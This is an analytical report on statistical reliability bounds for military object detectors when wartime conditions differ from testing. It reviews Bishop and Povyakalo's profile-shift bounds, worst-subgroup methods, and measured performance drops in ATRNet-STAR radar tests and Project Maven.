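Planners may get the wartime weights badly wrong, and the bound in IEC 61508 does not apply when the test and operational profiles differ. Bishop and Povyakalo derived a bound that does apply, for a component that has passed every test. They did so with nuclear protection systems in mind, where testers expect no failures in the final test. A vehicle detector that fails on some images needs the weighted estimates of the previous section, but the case with no failures is the simplest illustration of how a wrong profile affects a bound.

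### Where a component could still be failing

Suppose testers run nᵢ tests in each class of demand i, without a failure, and class i makes up a share pᵢ of demands in use. The classes do the same job as strata. If the component fails with an unknown probability qᵢ in class i, its failure probability in use is Σ pᵢqᵢ. The bound is the highest value of this sum that a clean test leaves plausible:

1. The chance of passing every test is the product of (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ over all classes. As with the ordinary bound, testers rule out any set of qᵢ for which this chance is below α.
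2. Since (1 − q)^n is never larger than exp(−nq), every set that remains satisfies Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α). The left side is the number of failures that testers would have expected to see. At 95% confidence the right side is 3.0, so a clean test rules out any component that should have failed more than three times on average.
3. Among the remaining sets, testers look for the one that does most harm in use. Each expected test failure in class i adds pᵢ/nᵢ to the failure probability in use. In the worst case, all three expected failures therefore fall in the class with the largest pᵢ/nᵢ.

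This gives

bound = (largest pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

If a class has fewer than three tests, its failure probability reaches 1 before the three expected failures are used up. The remainder then goes to the class with the next largest ratio.

When the test profile matches the profile in use, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N in every class, and the formula reduces to the usual ln(1/α)/N. Otherwise the bound is S times larger, where S is the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share of the test. Bishop and Povyakalo also describe this as a loss of tests, because only N/S of the original N remain "relevant" to the new profile.

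### A shift of ten points

Their example of 3,000 clean tests, mentioned earlier, looks like this in full:

| Class | Tests | Share of test | Share in use | Bound if all the failures are in this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.08% |

The exact bound is 4.0% rather than 5.1%, because the approximation in step 2 is loose for a class with so few tests.

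The remedy is to add tests where the forecast is uncertain. If a class's share could be wrong by 10 percentage points, that class needs 10% of 3,000, or 300, extra tests. With 306 tests, class 3 no longer raises the bound. But if the ten points go to class 1 instead, its share rises from 7.8% to 17.8% of demands, and the bound could still rise by a factor of 2.3. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes prevents this, since every class then has enough tests for its original share plus ten points. That takes 1,500 more tests, a 50% increase over the original 3,000.

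Bishop and Povyakalo expect the extra testing to be modest in practice. In their example, giving each of 50 very rare classes at least five tests adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600. The extra tests protect the bound only while each rare class stays within about 0.1 percentage points of its forecast share. That limit may be reasonable for a rare type of pump failure, but snow can go from 1% to 20% of a detector's images if an offensive starts in January.

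Ehrenberger had proposed a rival formula, ln(1/α) × Σ pᵢ²/nᵢ. Bishop and Povyakalo report that it gives a bound of about 2 in 1,000 in this example. The formula as they print it gives 6 in 1,000, but both figures are far below the true bound of 40 in 1,000.

### The invented detector with a clean record

If the invented detector had passed all 3,000 of its test images, its 95% bound would be 0.1% under the test profile. If snow then rises from 1% of images in testing to 20% in the war, S is 20 and the bound is 2.0% (1.9% by the exact method). Only 150 of the 3,000 tests remain relevant, made up of all 30 snow images and 120 of the others.

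Adding 570 snow images would lower the bound to 0.22%. Urban images would then determine the bound, because their share rose from 9% to 20%. Adding 330 urban images as well would restore the original bound of 0.1%.

A Bayesian method can give some credit for the 2,850 clean tests instead of discarding them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive through spring and summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in the new season, partly because adverse conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. Under these and similar assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds little, because the result levels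 off at a value set by the assessor's prior beliefs.

The belief is easy to defend for the car because the car moves from harder conditions to easier ones. An army that moves a detector from summer test ranges to a winter war cannot make that argument.

### Testing for several possible wars

Planners who cannot forecast one profile may still be able to list a few. Using the formula for the bound, testers can choose enough images of each condition for the worst profile on the list. To keep the 95% bound at 0.1% in every case, each condition needs 3,000 times its highest share:

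| Condition | Winter war | Summer campaign | Desert war | Highest share | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 30% | 45% | 10% | 45% | 1,350 |
| Night | 25% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 900 |
| Desert | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% | 1,800 |
| Urban | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 600 |
| Snow | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 600 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 175% | 5,250 |

Because no one knows which war will come, the test has to cover each condition at its highest share across the listed wars. These shares total 175%, so the test needs 75% more images than it would for one known profile. The bound then holds for any war in which no condition exceeds its highest share, including wars not on the list.

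If planners will say only that no condition will make up more than 40% of wartime inputs, the test needs about 1,200 images of each condition, or 6,000 in all. If they will not set any limit, it needs 3,000 of each, or 15,000 in all. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes a related method, in which testers find the parts of the profile where a change would raise the risk most and give them extra tests.

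### The worst subgroup of a given size

A system can meet an overall guarantee while doing much worse on one group of demands. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested software that silences false alarms in intensive care, with the requirement that at most 5% of silenced alarms be genuine. About 3% were genuine overall, but when the monitor had no usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were. If such cases made up nearly half of the silenced alarms, as they might in another hospital, the software would exceed its overall limit.

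In that study, the researchers knew which group to look at. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead search for the worst performance over every possible subgroup above a chosen size. Testers first choose the attributes that may define a subgroup, such as terrain and distance. The worst 5% subgroup is then the 5% of the data with the highest expected failure rates given those attributes.

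This applies to an unknown profile because, as *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) points out, searching for the worst subgroup amounts to searching for the worst new distribution in which no kind of input becomes more than a fixed number of times as common. For a 5% subgroup, that number is 20, and it plays the same role as S.

The invented detector's measured failure rates, which ran from 1% on clear days to 30% in snow, give:

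| Smallest subgroup considered | Largest increase in any kind of image | Worst failure rate, subgroups by condition | Worst failure rate, any images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 5 times | 7% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 10 times | 12% | 25% |
| 5% | 20 times | 14% | 50% |
| 1% | 100 times | 30% | 100% |

The worst 5% of the test by condition, for example, is all the snow images (1% of the test) plus some of the urban images (4%). In the winter war, where snow became 20 times as common, the weighted failure rate was 8.9%, below the limit of 14%.

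In the last column, a subgroup can consist of any images, so the worst 5% includes every failure in the test. This gives the same limit as multiplying the overall failure rate by the largest increase, which is the safety margin discussed earlier. The tighter column also assumes that the failure rate within each condition stays the same.

Li, Namkoong and Xia also ask how small a subgroup of the test can be before the worst failure rate among subgroups of that size becomes unacceptable. If the army can accept a 10% failure rate, the answer for this detector is 12.5% of the test. The detector therefore meets the requirement in any war where no condition becomes more than eight times as common as it was in the test. A buyer could use this figure to compare two detectors without agreeing on a forecast of wartime conditions.

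The method needs more data. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), estimating the average over the worst share a of cases can take about 1/a times as many samples as estimating the overall average. For the worst 5%, that is 20 times as many, which matches the drop from 3,000 tests to 150 relevant ones. The table above does not account for sampling uncertainty, and its snow rate comes from only 30 images.

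### Rescaling by the code that runs

Testers of conventional software can describe a profile by how often each piece of code runs, which they can measure automatically. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, used these frequencies to adjust a reliability bound without dividing the inputs into classes.

The argument begins with one fault that causes a failure with probability λ per test, and assumes that developers repair any fault as soon as it causes a failure. The chance that the fault survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)^T. A fault with a large λ would probably have been found already, and one with a small λ rarely causes a failure, so the chance is highest in between, when λ is 1/(T + 1). It never exceeds about 0.37/T, so a program with N faults fails on the next test with a probability of at most about 0.37N/T.

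Bishop then assumes that each fault sits in one piece of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that piece runs. Suppose a program has three pieces of ten lines each, one that always runs and two branches, only one of which runs each time. In testing, one branch ran 99% of the time and the other 1%. If use splits evenly between them, the rarely tested branch runs 50 times as often as in testing and the other about half as often. Averaged over the lines of code, the bound rises by a factor of 17. If testing had split evenly, the average bound would have stayed the same however later use split between the branches. Bishop calls such a test "fair", but doubts that real programs, with their loops and shared subroutines, allow a perfectly fair one.

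For a program that decides when to shut down a reactor, the effect of a new profile depended on how the program had been tested. Testing it with mostly central input values and then running it with mostly extreme ones raised the failure-rate bound by a factor of 346. After testing with evenly spread inputs, the largest increase was a factor of 1.2. Bishop also measured the failure rates of 12 known faults in the program, and they stayed within the rescaled bounds.

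Bishop later tried the method on industrial control logic with six known faults (*Estimating PLC logic program reliability*). One fault caused a failure on 40% of tests designed to exercise the outputs evenly, but on only 0.014% of tests with uniformly random inputs. The logic's failure probability rose about a thousandfold when the inputs changed from random to balanced. That increase would have exceeded a bound based on the average scale factor, so only the more pessimistic version of the method held.

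The calculation is almost meaningless for a neural network, because every piece of the network's code runs about equally often in desert and in snow. The method would give a scale factor of about 1 for any change of theatre, however much the failure rate rose. It assumes that a fault's failure rate changes only if the code runs more or less often. Bishop acknowledged that the rate could also change if the values passing through the code changed, and this is the main way that failures arise in a neural network.

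Researchers have looked for a part of a neural network that could play the role of a line of code in testing. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reviews neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage on a small digit recogniser with two test inputs, so full coverage is little evidence about the rest of the input space. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) warns that such measures may not help testers find failures on natural inputs. Without a link between a unit's activity and the failures it causes, testers have nothing to rescale for a different operational profile.

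Bishop's method can still help with the ordinary code around a detector, such as the routines that convert coordinates or cut crops from a large image.

### Conditions that nobody tested

So far, every condition in the war has appeared somewhere in the test. Suppose instead that a share e of wartime demands is of a kind that testers never tried. For the other demands, the failure probability is at most q, a bound already adjusted to their wartime mix. No test result limits the failure probability on the new kind, so it could be as high as 1. The overall failure probability is then at most

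(1 − e)q + e

The derivation of Bishop and Povyakalo's bound leads to the same result. A class with no tests adds nothing to the expected number of failures in testing, so in the worst case the system can fail on every input in that class, and all three expected failures can still fall in the other classes.

| Share of untested kinds (e) | Bound if q = 0.1% | Bound if q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
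| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.01% |

If 1% of the images are of new kinds, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Running ten times as many tests on the familiar kinds, as in the right-hand column, then lowers the bound by less than a tenth.

A detector may not fail on every unfamiliar image. If 1% of images were unfamiliar and it failed on half of them, they would add only half a percentage point to its failure rate, but that half would be an untested judgement. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, make this kind of judgement explicit. They record an object detector's successes and failures separately for each combination of weather, light and similar conditions, then weight these records by how often they expect each combination to occur. A combination with no data gets full uncertainty, and the calculation falls back on a base rate that the engineers chose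 beforehand. With a base rate of one half, an untested 1% adds about half a point. The method shows which combinations lack evidence, but not whether one half was the right rate.

### Who could estimate the share of new conditions

If analysts have images from the war, they can count how many are of a kind missing from the test. If 299 independent images include none, the formula for a clean run gives 95% confidence that e is at most 1%. Combining this with a 95% bound on q gives at least 90% confidence in the bound on the total, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

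A single collection of images can also be used to estimate the chance that the next image will be of a kind not in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds that occur exactly once divided by the number of images. This works because, if each image is removed in turn and treated as the next one, its kind is new only if no other image in the collection shares it. If 12 of 1,000 images are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance is about 1.2%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the same quantity for machine learning, as the share of all data whose labels do not appear in the training data.

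The size of e depends on how finely analysts divide inputs into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) analyzed readings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. The readings fell into 14 kinds by activity alone, 44 by activity and sensor tilt, and 78 when intensity of movement was also included. With a still finer division, about 95% of the readings belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. Similarly, a vehicle detector might have plenty of images for "tank in snow" but none for "T-72 in wet snow at dusk with a cage on its turret". Coarse kinds give a small e, but the failure rate within each kind is then less likely to stay constant.

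Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, count new kinds of failure instead of new kinds of input. This suits a buyer better in one respect, because an unfamiliar image does no harm if the detector handles it correctly. Their method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if testers check it after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. The method requires test inputs drawn from actual use, or from a distribution that differs from actual use in a known way.

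When records are few, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a range for each class's expected share of demands. If m of M logged demands fall in a class, its expected share lies between m/(s + M) and (m + s)/(s + M), where the assessor chooses s to set the weight given to prior ignorance. With s = 2 and 1,000 logged images, a condition that never appeared could still have an expected share of up to 0.2%. Their own demonstration, in which language models read chemical hazard pages, had no usage log, and they declared the shares themselves.

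All these calculations assume that the records are a sample from the use that matters. A thousand images from summer exercises can give a small e for next summer's exercises, but they provide no evidence about a winter war. Before a war, the closest available sample is a set of past deployments. For each one, analysts could compare the images that came back with the conditions listed beforehand and calculate the share that fitted none of them. If the next war is no more unusual than the past ones, the chance that its share exceeds the highest of n past shares is at most 1/(n + 1). With five deployments, the highest past share would therefore be an upper bound with only 83% confidence, and 95% confidence would take 19 deployments. Few armies could find 19 comparable deployments with similar sensors.

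Instead of estimating e, a commander can ask how large it could be before the detector became unacceptable. If the limit is c, the answer is (c − q)/(1 − q). For the clean detector in the winter war, where the bound q is 2%, a limit of 5% means that up to about 3% of the images could be of kinds that nobody tested. Intelligence staff who know what the enemy has been buying and building are better placed than the engineers who ran the test to judge whether 3% is plausible.

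## Measured performance in new theatres, seasons and sensors

A worst-case bound on wartime performance has to allow for failure on every image taken in conditions that nobody tested. Real recognisers rarely do quite that badly, but some come close. In a recent comparison on radar images, two of the strongest networks identified the right vehicle about 96% of the time under familiar conditions, but between 16% and 43% of the time on new ground or from new angles. Their accuracy fell by only 7 to 11 points when the radar band changed.

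### Satellite photographs from new places and years

*WILDS* (2020) collected datasets whose test images differ from the training images in realistic ways, such as place or date. In its satellite task, a model sorts images into 62 kinds of land or building use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The task has 76,863 training images and 11,327 test images from 2002 to 2013, and another 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018. Miller and colleagues took their satellite images from this task.

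Accuracy can drop on new images because they are unfamiliar or because they are harder. Suppose a model scores 90% in familiar countries and 70% in a new one. If a model trained in the new country would score only 75% there, perhaps because of frequent haze, then unfamiliarity explains 5 of the 20 points and difficulty explains the other 15. A commander faces a 30% failure rate whatever the cause, but training on local images would cut it only to 25%. *WILDS* aimed to compare each model with a suitable baseline of this kind, but practical constraints often prevented this, so the paper chose baselines case by case.

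*WILDS* selected datasets on which standard models showed large drops in performance, and left out others where a real change had done little harm. It is therefore good evidence that ordinary changes of place and time can cause large drops, but nobody can use it to estimate how often they do.

Later researchers have reused the satellite task, but apparently not always the same version. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes over 340,000 training images from 45 countries and about 72,000 test images from 17 others, all taken between 2014 and 2017. None of these details match the description by Miller and colleagues. A buyer whose supplier cites a result on this task should ask which images the result is based on.

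The California aircraft experiment, in which errors rose about sevenfold, is closer to military use than telling shopping malls from bridges.

### Radar images of vehicles on new ground

Radar works at night and through cloud, so one might expect a radar recogniser to travel better than one that uses photographs. The largest public test of this is *ATRNet-STAR*, whose creators flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five Chinese settings. They compared ten networks, and these are the results for all ten and for the two strongest:

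| What differs between training and test | Training images | Test images | Accuracy, all ten networks | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 29,284 | 76–96% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Scene | 19,584 | 77,791 | 13–34% | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Depression angle | 24,361 | 73,014 | 22–43% | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Side of the vehicle in view | 18,636 | 78,739 | 15–29% | 21.1% | 26.4% |
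| Radar band | 27,711 | 27,763 | 61–89% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 24,361 | 73,014 | 49–85% | 83.1% | 84.6% |

In the scene test, the networks trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then were tested on vehicles in a city, a factory and woodland. In the viewing-angle test, they trained on views from one sixth of the circle around each vehicle and had to recognise it from the other five sixths. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

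The table somewhat overstates the effect of the changes, because the networks in the first row had more than twice as many training images as any of the others. Shaya avoided this problem by scoring the same trained network in both settings. A ConvNeXt network trained on the two simple scenes was 96.8% accurate on held-out images from those scenes and 22.8% accurate on images from the new scenes. If the roughly 1,960 held-out images were independent, they would support a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate, but the network failed on 77% of the images from the new scenes.

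Shaya then looked for the cause by training separate networks on altered images. Some images had a blank square over the vehicle, leaving only the ground around it. Others showed only the square containing the vehicle.

| What the network sees | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

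From the ground alone, the network identified the vehicle three times out of four in familiar scenes but did little better than guessing in new ones. In 2004 and 2005, researchers had warned of the same shortcut in the older MSTAR images. When only a narrow frame of ground remained in those images, Shaya's network was still right 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points that the network lost. This may be partly because the square left visible still contains ground, since a typical vehicle's box fills only about a third of it. The vehicle itself also looks different. In the city and factory, buildings and trees can block the radar, and in woodland the echoes from nearby trees overlap the vehicle's own.

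The size of the drop also depends on how developers train the network. ConvNeXt scored 4.2% in woodland in the original comparison and 20.0% in Shaya's. Both scores are very poor, but two competent teams can get results that differ almost fivefold.

The results for radar band and polarisation are the best public evidence that performance can survive a change of sensor, but they may overstate how robust the networks are. The drone carried antennas for both bands, and the test images show the same vehicles in the same surroundings as the training images, so a network that relied on the ground around a vehicle could keep doing so. *ATRNet-STAR* has also not yet tested a change of resolution, which an army would face if it moved a recogniser from a drone's radar to a satellite's.

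### Gaps in the viewing angle

The depression angle depends on how high an aircraft flies and how far away it stays, so a new air-defence threat can change it overnight. Shaya measured the cost with the amount of training data held at 230 images per vehicle type, whichever angles the images came from:

| Gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
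| None (one training angle) | | 83–89% |
| 15° | 57% | 37–73% |
| 30° | 39% | 30–47% |
| 45° | 26% | 22–30% |

Adding training angles did not help unless they were closer to the test angle. When tested at 45°, a network trained only at 30° was 71.0% accurate, and one trained at both 30° and 60° was 71.3%. Replacing some of the 30° images with less useful ones from 15° reduced accuracy to 63.9%. Steep views were the hardest to generalise to, and no combination of other training angles gave more than 42% accuracy at 60°.

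Collecting more images at the training angle seems to help only at nearby angles. In the original comparison, ConvNeXt was trained on about three times as many images, all taken at 15°. The model was 63% accurate at 30°, against 55% for Shaya's smaller set. At 60° the figures were 21% and 22%. The two teams used different training methods and test images, so this comparison is rough.

An army may have pictures of most enemy vehicles from every angle but only a few views of a new type. Shaya's most worrying result for an army comes from imitating this situation with networks trained at 15° and tested at 60°. When the training set had no 60° images, accuracy was 22.4%. When it included 60° images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%. The networks classified 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30, apparently because they had learned to associate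 the steep view with the 30.

A tester who reported only average accuracy would have recorded a large improvement and missed the poor results on the ten neglected types. The 30 well-covered types scored 68.6%, which raised accuracy over all 40 from 22.4% to about 54%. If the enemy then fielded enough of the neglected types to make up 80% of the vehicles in view, accuracy would be about 21%.

Since the crew always knows the viewing angle, Shaya suggests comparing it with the closest angle in the library for each candidate type and sending the new image to an analyst when the difference is large. This requires enough analysts but not a better network.

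### The Air Force's 90% and 25%

A US Air Force example from 2021 is often cited as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) carried the story on 13 December under a headline about a targeting AI that "thought it had a 90% success rate". The account comes from Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then responsible for intelligence and surveillance on the Air Staff.

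Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an algorithm that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" in this second trial. The algorithm's confidence in those answers was 90%. Simpson said it had performed well under perfect conditions but gave no figure, so the size of the drop is unknown.

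Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and the public account does not give the number of images, the result is weak evidence about the effect of any one change. It is stronger evidence that software may report high confidence even when most of its answers are wrong, since this software was wrong about three times in four while reporting 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, said that this kind of brittleness comes from training on too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Defense One added that armed forces may have plenty of one type of data, such as overhead imagery, and very little of any other, because the other types had no use on the battlefield.

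### Project Maven from Somalia to Ukraine

Project Maven is the fullest public record of a military object-recognition system moving between theatres. Its software first processed live video in December 2017, from a small ScanEagle drone. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that after a few days the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. Over about eight days the team updated the algorithm six times, and accuracy rose to around 80%.

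The developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said the new location differed just enough to matter, perhaps with more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. He wanted the team to refine the software during the first five days of any real deployment.

This is the best-known case of a quick recovery, since about a week of updates halved the failure rate. But the figures came from the head of the project, without a count of objects. If the team had scored only 20 independent objects each time, the rise from 60% to 80% could easily have been luck. The 80% also applies only to the place where the team retrained the model.

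Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, gives a less flattering account in her book *Project Maven*. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that the first software went to special operators in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software analysed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. A specialist from the project then helped the operators adjust it, and during a live raid it detected a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, Kraus writes, more than half of its detections were wrong.

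The two accounts disagree about where the first trial took place, since Government Executive put it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Their accuracy figures may be compatible, because a detector that finds 80 of 100 objects and raises 100 false alarms has found 80% of the objects, yet 56% of its detections are wrong. Neither source gives enough detail to tell whether the figures are compatible. Weisgerber's *The US Military’s AI Can’t Find Targets On Its Own* reports that Gen. Mike Holmes, the head of Air Combat Command, said nearly two years after the project began that the algorithms were still not as reliable as teams of people.

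The algorithms later improved in desert conditions, but much of the gain did not carry over elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy there fell to 30% or lower.

In Ukraine, both the place and the targets had changed. Manson said detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% after the Russian invasion of February 2022. The algorithms could not recognise tanks or objects in snow. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off, which made them useless for judging whether a strike had worked.

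The usual figure for snow comes from a Bloomberg story of February 2024. According to The Kyiv Independent's account of the story, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. The account gives no figure for soldiers in snow. If they also did much worse, part of Maven's drop came from harder images, as with the hazy country, and better training would recover less of it. It is also unclear whether the 60% includes snow images. If it does, and they made up a fifth of the total, Maven's accuracy on the rest was about 67%.

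An earlier demonstration tested the steps from satellite picture to weapon, but it could not have revealed the problem because it involved one tank and no snow. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes the demonstration, which took place on a summer evening in 2020 at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. The software identified a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

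### How quickly Maven recovered in Ukraine

The Americans responded to the failures in Ukraine by collecting more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asking their suppliers for better algorithms. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes companies retraining the algorithms overnight. Detection scores began to rise, although Manson stresses that the recovery took time. By May, according to Kraus, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians with Maven's help, including 267 on one day.

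Those numbers show that people found the system useful, but they don't measure its accuracy, because people were checking what it found. *Point, click, destroy* adds that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after it arrived in Ukraine. If a square kilometre held five real vehicles and the software found three of them, only 3 of its 13 detections would be correct.

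Recovery in Ukraine depended on conditions that may not exist in a future war. The tanks had lined up on a road where satellites could photograph them, and the Americans were not under attack. The team also had more than 1,500 algorithms, which it cut down to about two dozen in 2021–22 for use in Ukraine. An army without so many to choose from would have to wait for new training, and a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

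The Pentagon has since tried to collect the images before a war. In 2023 it began a large effort to photograph Chinese ships, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy is still well below the desired level. On drone boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking of a ship.

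### Whether foundation models narrow the drop

A foundation model learns first from a very large general collection, after which developers adapt it to a particular task with fewer examples. Many people hope that this broad experience will make a recogniser less dependent on the conditions in its final training set. SARATR-X tests the hope for radar, because its developers gave it about 180,000 radar images before it learned any vehicle types. *ATRNet-STAR* also includes HiViT, a network with the same architecture but without the radar images:

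| What changes | HiViT, accuracy | SARATR-X, accuracy | HiViT, drop from familiar conditions | SARATR-X, drop from familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.8% | 96.4% | | |
| Scene | 15.8% | 19.5% | 71 points | 77 points |
| Depression angle | 31.4% | 39.9% | 55 points | 57 points |
| Side in view | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64 points | 70 points |
| Radar band | 70.7% | 89.2% | 16 points | 7 points |
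| Polarisation | 67.1% | 84.6% | 20 points | 12 points |

The radar images made SARATR-X more accurate in every row. They cut the drop in accuracy from a new band by more than half and the drop from a new polarisation by two fifths. The drops from a new scene or a new view did not shrink, because accuracy rose more under familiar conditions than under new ones.

Shaya found one possible reason. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate than ConvNeXt under familiar conditions, so it was better at using the ground. Its developers had trained it to fill in hidden parts of radar images, which are mostly terrain. That training may have taught it a lot about terrain, though Shaya has not tested this explanation. In the new scenes, SARATR-X was 16.8% accurate on whole images, 6 points behind ConvNeXt, whereas it was 3 points ahead in the original comparison. Which model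 does better in new scenes therefore depends on the training method, but neither came close to solving the problem.

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* adapted four versions of CLIP, a foundation model trained on captioned photographs, to ordinary satellite photographs. The paper reports that adding a constraint during this final training consistently improved accuracy under changes of both place and date. This shows that the way developers adapt a foundation model affects how much of its robustness it keeps. The result fits the earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that pre-training raised accuracy on old and new satellite images together, so the better models still lost accuracy when conditions changed.

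### Spare parts and network intrusions

RAND, a research organisation that works for the US Air Force, studied the same problem outside image recognition. Flying units deploy with spare parts meant to last 30 days, so the Air Force has to predict which parts will fail. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) trained machine-learning models on maintenance records of the A-10C attack aircraft. The models predicted failures better than the current method and were much more cost-effective.

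The records came from peacetime, however, and the researchers could not tell whether packages based on them would be adequate in a war. They concluded that AI cannot make up for scarce wartime data and cannot estimate truly rare failures, which may be more common in combat. They propose regular retraining once the war has begun, but that does little for the first 30 days, the period the package is meant to cover.

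In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a companion volume, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) found distribution shift in the standard datasets for detecting network intrusions and malicious programs. Old examples become less useful, and discarding them leaves developers with less training data, which limits how good detection software can become.

They recommend dividing a dataset into segments to estimate how fast performance decays, and so how long a system can serve before it needs complete retraining. If accuracy starts at 95%, falls by 2 points a month and must stay above 85%, the system can serve for five months. This calculation suits gradual change. A recogniser moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines encounters the whole change on the first day, and a decay rate measured in Afghanistan would not have predicted it.

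### What the public figures leave out

Nobody has published a test score and a wartime score for the same version of a military recogniser, with the number of images used for each. Maven's budget is classified, and the project has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests. Nearly all of its public figures since 2017 come from Manson, who wrote both the Bloomberg magazine story and the book and gave the interviews, so when the reviews and interviews agree about the Philippines, they are repeating one reporter's findings. Kraus also suggests that the people who ran the project may sometimes have given Manson a curated view.

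The public datasets give exact counts, but they were collected in conditions very different from war. *ATRNet-STAR* contains radar images of civilian vehicles parked at set distances from one another. The flights were mostly at night, in light wind and without rain, so the data do not measure how weather affects radar recognition. Neither these data nor the Maven figures show how fog affects a detector or how its performance changes when an army switches from daylight to thermal cameras.

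The two kinds of evidence are probably biased in opposite directions. Researchers choose datasets on which models fail, because those make useful benchmarks, while a programme's managers have reason to publicise its successes. The classified records may not resolve this either. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's own team struggled to work out how to measure an algorithm's accuracy, partly because it had no figures for how well people did the same job.

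## When the enemy changes the inputs

Weather can change what a detector sees, as when Maven's algorithms could not cope with snow in Ukraine. An enemy also determines much of what a detector has to recognise, by choosing which vehicles to send, by what route and at what hour. Some of these choices have nothing to do with the detector. For example, Russia used to keep its Shahed attack drones for strikes on infrastructure far behind the front. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025), Russian forces began using them close to the front as production rose in spring and summer 2025. Any drone-recognition software there would have had to recognise a new mix of drones.

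An enemy can also react to being found, by hiding, dispersing, putting out decoys or mixing with civilian traffic. Attacks on the algorithm itself are a separate subject with its own tests.

### A profile that depends on the system

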